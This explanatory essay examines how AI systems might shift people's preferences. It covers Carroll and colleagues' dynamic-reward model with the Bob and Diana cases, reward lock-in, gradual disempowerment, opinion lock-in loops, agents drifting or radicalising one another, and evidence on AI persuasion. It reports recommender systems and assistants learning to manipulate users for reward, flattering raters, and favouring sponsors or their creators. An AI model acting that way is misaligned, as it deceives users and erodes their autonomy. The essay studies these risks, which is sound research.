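Everitt and colleagues prove that this kind of incentive to influence X is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to the reward. The user's original opinions are not on such a path, because no post can change what she thought before she saw it. This is true even though the feed might have earned more reward if she had started with different opinions.

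The test shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so it can't rule out the objection that an agent gains very little by changing people compared with serving their existing tastes. Whoever draws the diagram must also know what affects what. Everitt and colleagues add that such diagrams are poor at representing causal relationships that change over time. This matters for an agent that spends months with someone whose reactions keep changing.

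### A model in which the person can change

According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell proposes making AI safer by having machines try to learn and satisfy human preferences instead of pursuing fixed goals. He argues that nobody can write down and correctly weigh everything that matters. But if a machine can change those preferences, it is unclear which ones it should satisfy. Carroll, Russell and three colleagues take up this problem in their 2024 paper.

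Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores what happens. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model, the DR-MDP, lets it change along with the person. It has five parts:

- States (S) describe the world outside the person's head.
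- Cognitive states (Θ) describe whatever in the person affects how they rate the agent's actions. Each one has the symbol θ.
- Actions (A) are what the agent can do.
- The transition function (T) gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the agent's action.
- The family of reward functions (R_θ) contains one function for each cognitive state.

A cognitive state can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad category because the usual methods of inferring what people want don't separate them. For example, a man who has just eaten breakfast may seem to have lost his taste for eggs. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to say his preferences had changed, or to say this of someone who has only learned a new fact. So a change from one reward function to another is not always a preference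 shift, let alone a change in values.

The paper's main example is a man called Bob. His AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content puts him in an "influenced" cognitive state, in which he believes conspiracy theories and wants more of them. If the system does nothing, he returns to his "natural" state. The outside world stays the same throughout. Bob rates each action as follows:

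| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

The paper discusses the ratings of conspiracy content directly. The ratings for doing nothing come from another of its examples, which has the same mathematical structure. All four numbers are invented.

Each row also applies to times when Bob is in the other cognitive state. Natural Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy content now or later, even if he comes to love it. Influenced Bob would want the system to keep showing it even if he stopped believing it. In the model, a person's wishes about how others should treat his future self can conflict with what that future self wants.

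### How adding up satisfaction favours changing Bob

One obvious objective is to rate each moment by what the person thinks at that moment and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

U_RT = the sum over all steps t of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t, a_t is the action, and s_t and s_{t+1} are the situations before and after it. According to Carroll and colleagues, feeds trained by reinforcement learning roughly maximise this sum, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state at the time of the click.

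Each step is a day, and Bob begins in his natural state. If the system shows him conspiracy content on the first day, he hates it and the system scores −100. By the second day he is influenced, so showing him the same content scores +100 that day and every day after. If the system does nothing, it scores 10 a day.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −100 |
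| 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 3 days | 30 | 100 |
| 10 days | 100 | 800 |

The system scores higher by leaving Bob alone if it runs for one or two days, and by turning him into a conspiracy theorist if it runs for three or more. If it changes him, the system loses 110 points on the first day, because it gets −100 instead of +10. It then gains 90 points on every later day, so a longer horizon increases the total gain from changing him.

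Discounting later rewards has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. Suppose the system counts all future days but multiplies each reward by a factor g for every day it is delayed. Doing nothing is then worth 10/(1 − g), and showing conspiracy content is worth −100 + 100g/(1 − g). The second figure is larger whenever g is above 0.55, so the system shows Bob the content at g = 0.9 but not at g = 0.5.

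Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the person can't reverse. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. Bob's case doesn't quite meet these conditions because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic works the same way.

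A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob is better off, since his ratings over ten days total 800 instead of 100, and that overruling him may seem paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues reply that the total is meaningful only if 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 points from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense even between different people. One could also say that if natural Bob dreads the change, he should give it a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later gains. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

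Another of the paper's examples makes real-time reward harder to defend. Suppose a system's influence makes someone rate everything more generously. Before the change, she gives 5 points to a day on which the system leaves her alone and 0 to a day on which it influences her. Afterwards she gives 25 and 20. Over five days, leaving her alone earns 25 points. Influencing her for four days and leaving her alone on the fifth earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25, or 85. Real-time reward therefore favours influence, but only because her ratings have become more generous. She would rather be left alone both before and after the change.

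This objection depends on what the ratings measure. If the extra 20 points represented real happiness, some people would welcome the change despite her stated wishes. But thumbs-up ratings can't show whether a user is happier or has only become easier to please.

### Judging everything by Bob's first opinion

An apparent solution is to find out what Bob wants at the start and ignore any later change. The system would then have nothing to gain from making him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

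U_IR = the sum over all steps t of R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The only difference is that this objective scores every step using θ0, Bob's cognitive state at the start. A developer might end up with it by learning a model of what a user likes and then training an agent against that fixed model.

If Bob starts in his natural state, the system never shows him conspiracy content, which is what most people would want. It counts that content as −100 every day, however much he might come to enjoy it. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it counts every day of conspiracy content as +100. If a conversation with his sister changes his mind on the fourth day, he will rate the next item −100, but the system will still count it as +100, show it to him and draw him back in.

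Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Unlike the influence that real-time reward encourages, it may involve preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. In their example of a therapy chatbot, a user called Charlie at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns this and encourages them, even though he would later have questioned them. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in the same state of mind may repeat his original answer.

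Maximising initial reward can also move a person away from his starting state. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could give him the motivation he lacks, but if he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. An agent that maximises his initial reward would make him a poet and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues show that such cases can be made arbitrarily bad for the person who lives with the result.

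Many people would still want an assistant to give some weight to their earlier ambitions. Derek might reasonably ask it to keep him writing through a bad month. But initial reward gives no weight to anything he learns about poetry by trying it.

### Normative ambiguity

Carroll and colleagues call Bob's case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Over ten days, doing nothing scores 100 by natural Bob's reward function and −1,000 by influenced Bob's. Always showing conspiracy content scores −1,000 by natural Bob's and 1,000 by influenced Bob's. Alternating between the two, with five days of each, scores −450 and 0, so neither Bob would choose it. Perfect information about both reward functions wouldn't solve the problem, because the two Bobs disagree about what the system should do.

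If the system recorded Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, it could identify which version of Bob it was dealing with, but its designers would still have to decide which version's ratings counted.

Most people will feel that natural Bob is obviously right. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition by using the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and won't welcome it.

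Many people who object to converting Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana to exercise. But the two cases have the same actions, ratings and transitions, so any formula that uses only those must treat them the same way. If it rules out converting Bob, it also rules out nudging Diana. The cases differ in facts the model leaves out, such as whether conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise is good for people.

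Carroll and colleagues accept that including those facts in the model would help in principle, but doubt that anyone could gather all the relevant ones for an assistant that deals with every part of someone's life. A designer can choose the right answer by hand for Bob and for Diana, but not for every hobby, friendship and political opinion that a general assistant might affect. The paper then compares eight possible objectives, each of which can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be much use.

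### Why nobody has to intend it

A system can have an incentive to change Bob without understanding him or plotting against him. Suppose a developer's training process tries many small variations of a feed, and one happens to show slightly more conspiracy content. Some of the users who see it come to like such content and give higher ratings, so the training process adjusts the feed towards that variation. The developer wanted satisfied users, and the feed may contain nothing that represents Bob's beliefs or a plan to change them.

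*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) says that an agent with an instrumental control incentive "wants" to influence something, and it puts "wants" in quotation marks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also addresses manipulation that a system's designers never intended. A company that sets out to manipulate its customers is a separate problem, though it may use the same technology.

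The two definitions of an incentive differ on side effects. Everitt and colleagues require that changing the person be a route to the reward. Under the broader definition from Carroll and colleagues, an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy influences the person's cognitive states, whether or not the influence earns any reward. For example, a coding agent's reward might depend only on whether its programs pass their tests. If its best programs all use an unfamiliar language, the programmer who reads them may gradually come to prefer it. Her new taste earns the agent nothing, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it, but it does have an influence incentive under the broader definition.

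Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition of an incentive because they don't think side effects are reliably harmless. But that definition makes incentives much easier to find, since almost any useful agent changes its user somehow. Russell's argument is about the narrower kind of incentive, in which the agent gets more reward because the person has changed. This incentive is stronger when the change brings more reward.

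### Whether the premises hold for today's agents

For Bob's story to happen to a real user, the agent's reward must depend on how the user has changed, and its training must count rewards far enough ahead for the change to increase its total reward. The agent must also be able to cause that change, and must try it often enough in training to learn that it does.

A feed that learns from clicks gets its reward from the same person it may change, but many chatbots do not. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In many such setups, the people judging the answers are not the chatbot's later users, so the incentive is to influence the judges, as Carroll and colleagues note. This could teach a model to flatter people or sound authoritative, and users would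 later meet the same habits, but the training would not reward the model for changing a particular user over several months.

A coding agent's reward usually depends on how its program does on tests, not on anyone's tastes. A test gives the same result whether or not the programmer has come to like the agent's style.

An agent's horizon is also easy to misjudge. An agent may take thousands of steps to complete a piece of software, and its training may count a reward that arrives only at the end, but that horizon covers the task, not the user's life. In standard training from human feedback, as Carroll and colleagues described it in 2024, the model learned to improve its next answer rather than the whole conversation. With a horizon of one step, Bob's system leaves his preferences as they are. A single answer can still flatter or mislead, but this kind of training doesn't reward a model for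 changing a user now to earn more reward later.

Some systems that choose one item at a time still optimise over a longer horizon. In 2016 YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. It picked one video at a time, but the watch time it maximised depended on everything the viewer did afterwards. Such a system updates its estimates from the sessions it produces, uses them to pick more videos, and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the estimates are accurate enough, this repetition leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole period. They add that real estimates are noisy, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter the results, so nobody knows how closely an actual feed approaches this limit.

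The same thing could happen with a personal agent. If a company kept releasing whichever version brought the most users back after three months, it would be selecting for effects that take three months to appear, even if each version was trained to optimize only its next answer.

The agent must also be able to change the person. Bob converts in a single step with complete certainty, which simplifies the arithmetic, but people usually change their minds very differently. If each attempt worked only one time in twenty, the system would collect many ratings of −100 before the first +100, and it would need a much longer horizon to make up for them. But an agent that keeps notes on its user could learn when he is tired or lonely and choose its moment. Carroll and colleagues assume that a system can recognise the person's cognitive state, and memory makes this assumption more realistic. Experiments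 are needed to measure how much AI actually changes people.

Training must then find the action that works. This is hard because a system that showed Bob one conspiracy video and stopped would learn only that he hated it. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent can't influence someone in a way that takes more steps than its training covers. Developers are unlikely to train an agent by letting it experiment on one person for ten years.

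An agent may not need to follow any one person for a long time to learn which changes in people increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues describe how one could learn how people's reward functions change by observing many people in different states, provided that people in the same state change in similar ways. A company with millions of users has records of this kind. An agent could combine one person's first month with another's sixth and learn that a change increases its reward. If the agent trains with simulated users instead, it can discover only the kinds of change that the simulation includes.

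Developers have a good reply to the argument as a whole. Much recent progress in agents has come from training on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code and proving theorems, and an agent can't pass a test by changing what its user wants. If developers trained personal agents mainly on whether they had booked the right flight or filled in a form correctly, Russell's argument would apply to very little of what they learned.

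The reply is weaker for advice and companionship. No program can check whether an assistant was right to encourage someone to leave a job, so a developer who wants to improve such advice has to rely on somebody's opinion of it, and the user's is the easiest to collect. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues knew of no common practice of training language models on users' ratings throughout a conversation, though ChatGPT already had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which training a model to get a thumbs-up from users produced harmful behaviour, though very rarely. The agents Silver and Sutton propose, which would learn from a user's feedback over months, would satisfy the first two premises by design. In announcing Muse, Meta didn't explain what the agent's training rewards, so outsiders can't tell how far the argument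 applies to it.

The argument is strongest for assistants and companions that learn from their users' approval over long periods, and weakest for agents that learn from passing tests. A programmer's tastes may still change over a year of working with a coding agent trained this way, but the agent will not have been rewarded for changing them.

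## The case that preferences will drift without any agent aiming at it

AI could change what people want even if no agent were rewarded for doing so. Suppose half the people in Joel's town use agents like his, and most of these agents suggest cycling because earlier users enjoyed it. Each agent gives its user a good suggestion, but the swimming pool loses customers and closes, and children in the town grow up without finding out whether they like swimming. On this view, the danger comes from people's reliance on AI, from competition, and from many agents acting at once.

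### Why culture has needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power. The paper argues that these systems serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, people can still vote and shop, but they lose the influence they had as workers.

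The argument about culture treats ideas, habits and values as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now every variant has needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. Harmful ones spread too, but those that ruined their hosts tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this an imperfect guardrail. It was also slow, since it worked through the failure of whole communities, so losing it would matter more over generations than over the next few years.

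Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still wrote the books and decided which ones to recommend. AI can write, recommend, summarise and increasingly read, so an idea may spread because AI systems process it easily, whether or not it benefits people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about their conversations with it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small in this case, but AI could generate and test new variants of ideas much faster than people do, leaving societies less time to learn which ones to avoid.

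Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture both reflects and shapes what people want. Many earlier societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that culture forms the values people use to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture would weaken their ability to correct either one. But if culture forms preferences, a culture can't count as good merely because it gives people what they have come to want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still compare how cultures affect human welfare. That comparison needs a standard of welfare based on more than people's current preferences, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

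### Learning from people who learn from models

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that a feedback loop will entrench existing beliefs and values until the alternatives become marginal or vanish. In this loop, developers train a model on what people write, people adopt some of the model's answers, and developers train the next model on what those people write.

An example with invented numbers shows how variety in opinions can shrink. Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate, from 0 to 100, how far people should put their careers before caring for an ageing parent. They all consult an assistant trained on their opinions, which answers with their average, 50. Each moves a fifth of the way towards that answer. The developer then retrains the assistant on their new opinions, and the process repeats.

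| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Gap between Ana and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 18 | 42 | 90 | 72 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 43.6 | 82 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 36.9 | 46.7 | 66.4 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 9.7 |

No step here is manipulative. The assistant reports the average view accurately, and giving some weight to other people's views is usually sensible.

The gap in this example would close even without retraining, because an assistant that always answered 50 would produce the same table. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) prove a similar result about writing style in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. When everyone conforms to the same degree, retraining changes the style people converge on but not how far apart they end up.

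Retraining matters more if the assistant has a bias. Suppose its training adds 10 points to the average opinion. If the developer never retrained it, it would answer 60 every time, and the three people's opinions would approach 60. With retraining, their average rises by 2 points a round, reaches 70 after ten rounds and keeps rising, because each new model adds 10 points to opinions that the previous one has already raised.

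People may also have preferences of their own that pull them back. Thejaswi and colleagues include this in their model:

new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

Here α is how quickly a writer adapts and λ is how strongly the writer conforms. If λ is one half, the differences between people settle at half their original size. In the example without the added leaning, Ana would settle at 30, Ben at 45 and Chloe at 75, however long they used the assistant. So variety survives if people have preferences that the assistant doesn't move. The equations hold the preferred style fixed, but if Ana's sense of what she owes her parents also shifted slightly each time she used the assistant, the gap would eventually close. Such a shift seems more likely for questions that people have never had to think about than for lifelong commitments.

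### The lock-in model and its evidence

Averaging makes opinions more alike, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also models how a group could become confidently wrong. In the model, an AI and its N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and users keep receiving new evidence of their own. The AI gives each user's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. Users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

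Each pass through the loop multiplies this echo by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is 1 or less, new evidence eventually outweighs the echo and everyone reaches the right answer. If it is more than 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence and the group locks into a false answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cause this lock-in.

A chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each person's view as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that AI acquires without human data counteract the feedback loop. Their model also assumes that users never account for the chatbot echoing their own views. It concerns a question with a true answer, so it applies less to questions such as how people should treat their parents.

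The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held a view on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's views. On all four topics, the agents ended up clustered near one extreme. Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so the models did more than average the views. But the experimenters told the agents how much to trust the authority, and how much real people would trust one is among the main uncertainties.

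Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a sustained loss of variety after such switches, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and are not certain what caused the drops. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects without their values becoming more alike.

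### People in groups with many agents

An experiment with mixed groups of people and AI agents gives more direct evidence that agents can shift a shared habit without trying to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues had participants describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed each one their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

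When agents made up an eighth of the group, its members agreed slightly more than people did on their own, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. When a third were agents, agreement fell by 23%. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was strong again, but the people had moved towards the agents. In the groups with few agents, about 80% of descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit. In the groups with mostly agents, only 5% did, and members listed triangles and squares instead.

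The agents were not told to win people over. Because they shared a model, they began with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. People at first avoided phrases from partners they took to be AI, but began using them as they became normal in the group. A weaker model had less effect. The result may not carry over to values, because people have little reason to care what they call a shape. Few real groups are three-quarters AI, but even when agents were a third of the group, they contributed 61% of its final vocabulary.

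### Agents with divided allegiances

The loop with Ana, Ben and Chloe had one assistant with no other interests to serve. In a real market, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Coasean Singularity?*, consumers, businesses and platforms all deploy agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) cites agents already on sale, including Pine AI's, which disputes bills by phone for customers, and 11x.ai's, which contacts potential buyers for sales teams. The paper points out that most training and testing assumes an agent should help the person it is talking to. That assumption is wrong when the agent is acting for someone in a dispute with that person.

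An agent can also serve interests that conflict with its user's. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), an assistant could favour an advertiser over its user without the user knowing. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a three-way conflict in which publishers want agents to show their advertisements, agent companies earn nothing from showing them, and users would rather not see them. It considers sharing the advertising revenue with agent companies as one solution, which would give them a reason to side with the publishers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer that profits from engagement has a conflict of interest even if nobody is harmed, and that the effects are hard to see in any one exchange.

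*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But a user who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to type it. Bias can also arise without a sponsor. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, find that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than those about other companies.

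Even a bias that nobody pays for has a large effect if enough people use the same model. The biases of a thousand careers advisers partly cancel out, because some favour safe jobs and others favour risky ones. As an invented example, suppose 50 million people ask one assistant for careers advice and it shifts 2% of them towards safer jobs. A million people then choose differently, all in the same direction. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that people may take such advice for neutral information and absorb its values without realising.

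### Web pages written for agents

Sellers can influence a shopper's agent by changing what it reads. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. For example, adding "high customer satisfaction" to a listing could sway an agent, while a human shopper who is already reading the reviews may ignore the phrase. The definition depends on the effect, so a seller who copies a successful rival without meaning to influence agents can also produce a mecha-nudge.

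The researchers studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They asked GPT-5 mini whether it would select or pass over each listing, then measured how well another model could predict that decision from the listing's text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release scored 0.645 bits, where 1 bit means perfect prediction. Later listings scored 0.143 bits higher, which closed 40% of the gap between 0.645 and a perfect score. A study with human shoppers found little or no change in how well the text predicted their choices.

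AI-written text doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers had a model rephrase old listings, the score rose by only 0.019 bits. The score also didn't rise for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike AI involvement. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that their data can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. A higher score means only that the agent's decisions became more predictable, possibly because poor listings became easier to reject. The study did not test whether buyers ended up with different goods or developed different tastes. Still, if agents draw up the shortlists, people will choose from and get used to whatever the agents select.

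Better reasoning may not protect agents from this. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents that reasoned more were less likely to accept a default option but more likely to follow what other people had chosen.

### Agents that shift each other's positions

Agents also read what other agents write. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages. The agents often started with weak opinions and became more convinced as they interacted. In one group of eight, most began on one side of a question and ended on the other.

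Deliberate influence works on agents too. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent played a person from a US social survey while another tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme. The second agent succeeded, especially with beliefs that already mattered to the character, and related beliefs shifted as well. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. If a personal agent were equally easy to sway, it might negotiate or donate based on a more extreme version of its user's views, and then bring the results back to the user.

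But agents may change position even without influencing one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that much of the shift in position in simulated debates could arise with no other agents present. About half the agents changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position, and far fewer did when a single line restated it. A personal agent that rereads its user's stated view before acting might therefore drift much less.

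### Objections and replies

Institutions that nobody chose have always shaped culture. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept the comparison with the printing press, which influenced what people thought, and therefore what was worth printing and what later generations thought. But they argue that the press's influence took generations and left a partly visible record, while AI's takes months or years and happens mostly in private conversations. These differences are a good reason to expect AI's influence to be harder to notice and correct, but not to expect the resulting values to be worse.

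Another objection is that rival models have different leanings, which might cancel out. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first moved towards the extremists' values about as far as agents on other models did, but then largely moved back. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which people's writing became more alike even when they used models from different companies. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* notes that the Etsy result also held across models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Having several companies therefore guards against one company's quirks but not against leanings that all their models share. Thejaswi and colleagues show that personalised models could preserve more variety, though Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may just replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

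People can also resist new technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual disempowerment thesis for counting only feedback that makes things worse and treating people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters struck over AI in 2023. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, which makes a single worldwide drift less likely. Evidence from Etsy supports Jedlička's point, since art sellers' listings didn't change where buyers might have objected.

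Kulveit and colleagues reply that refusing AI becomes harder once work and social life run through it. Thejaswi and colleagues similarly argue that each writer gains from sounding clear and fluent but ignores what everyone else loses when a distinctive voice disappears. People may therefore conform more than they would collectively choose to. Jedlička is persuasive about harms people can see, such as lost jobs, but a slow narrowing of taste gives them much less to protest about.

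### Telling drift from ordinary cultural change

If AI were changing people's preferences, people should move towards the leanings of the model they use, and users of different models should move in different directions. Changes should also follow new releases. A recession or a war, by contrast, would affect people whichever assistant they used, so a survey showing only that people had become more alike would not show that AI was responsible.

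The clearest test would randomly assign volunteers to use assistants with different known leanings, or no assistant, for a year. Researchers would measure the volunteers' values before, after, and again some months later. Qiu and colleagues suggest a practical way to do part of this, using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents. It runs each group's members both alone and together, to separate the effect of interaction from the model's own drift.

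Such an experiment would probably underestimate the effect on society, because the volunteers without an assistant would still read AI-written articles and talk to friends who use one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that there may soon be no human behaviour that AI hasn't already influenced. Comparing communities that adopt AI at different times could help. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) makes a testable prediction about Hakka, a minority Chinese language. If people produce less Hakka themselves and reuse more standardised AI text, later collections of the language should contain less variety, unless human contributors make up the loss. According to the paper, AI could instead help people produce more Hakka without narrowing it.

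None of these tests would settle whether human participation has stopped protecting people from harmful culture. Evidence that it has would be a practice that kept spreading because agents recommended it, even as the people who had tried it gave it up. Sydney is the closest case so far because companies had to modify their models to suppress it, but it was a chatbot's persona rather than a way of living.

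## The case that the danger is overstated

Some researchers expect AI to change people much less than the arguments about reward and drift suggest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than even champion debaters. But Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks it is harder to win attention and change settled views. Other sceptics argue that a company that steered its users would lose customers, that people choose their agents freely, and that influencing one another is a normal part of life. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from politics, so their case is stronger for beliefs than for wants, habits and values.

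### Few occasions to persuade

A persuasive message works only if someone receives it and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) include both steps when they compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Experiments usually pay people to take part, which guarantees that they receive the message. Simon cites the group's estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But low costs help only if enough people will listen, and the same group found traditional campaigning much easier to expand.

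People rarely discuss politics with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do bring up politics are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. In the paper's experiment, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing a position whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did.

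Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans paid for about 90% of them, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Voters' response to chatbots is better evidence. When one campaign used them to canvass by text message, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

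Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include shaping preferences and capturing attention. On that definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

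An agent that already works for someone can get their attention much more easily. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that the main limit on persuasion today is the supply of personal interaction. If people spend many hours with AI, it could have a large effect on their opinions without being unusually skilled at persuasion. Companies can also create opportunities for persuasion. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled the share of users whom their covert arguments reached by adding an economics story to their platform's daily digest and suggesting topics on its home page, though many users still never encountered one of the arguments.

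An agent can also influence someone without discussing anything, as Joel's did when it stopped suggesting swimming. *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025) discusses a prediction by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn that competition for people's attention may give way to a trade in their intentions. For example, hotels might pay to reach someone whose agent knows she is about to book a holiday. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out influence through recommendations because he is interested in the direct persuasion that experiments measure. So the shortage of occasions limits how far AI can argue people into new beliefs, but it does little to stop an agent's default choices from becoming its user's habits.

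### The record of campaigns and advertising

Mass persuasion has a poor record, even when campaigns pay to reach people. Simon and Altay (2025) review the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. One analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Nine further experiments found the same. Repetition doesn't seem to help much either. In another study, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects.

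Commercial advertising does slightly better. Spending 1% more on it typically raises sales by about 0.1%. This result is relevant because it concerns purchases, while most of the other studies concern votes and opinions.

Simon and Altay find little evidence that people change their politics to match a long-term partner's. Couples mostly agree because they chose each other partly for their views. A personal agent may resemble a partner more than an advertisement, but if years of living together have so little effect, it is unclear why an AI companion would have more. Some well-known manipulation techniques may also be overrated. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* cites a 1997 study of reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, in which the effect had weakened considerably after a week.

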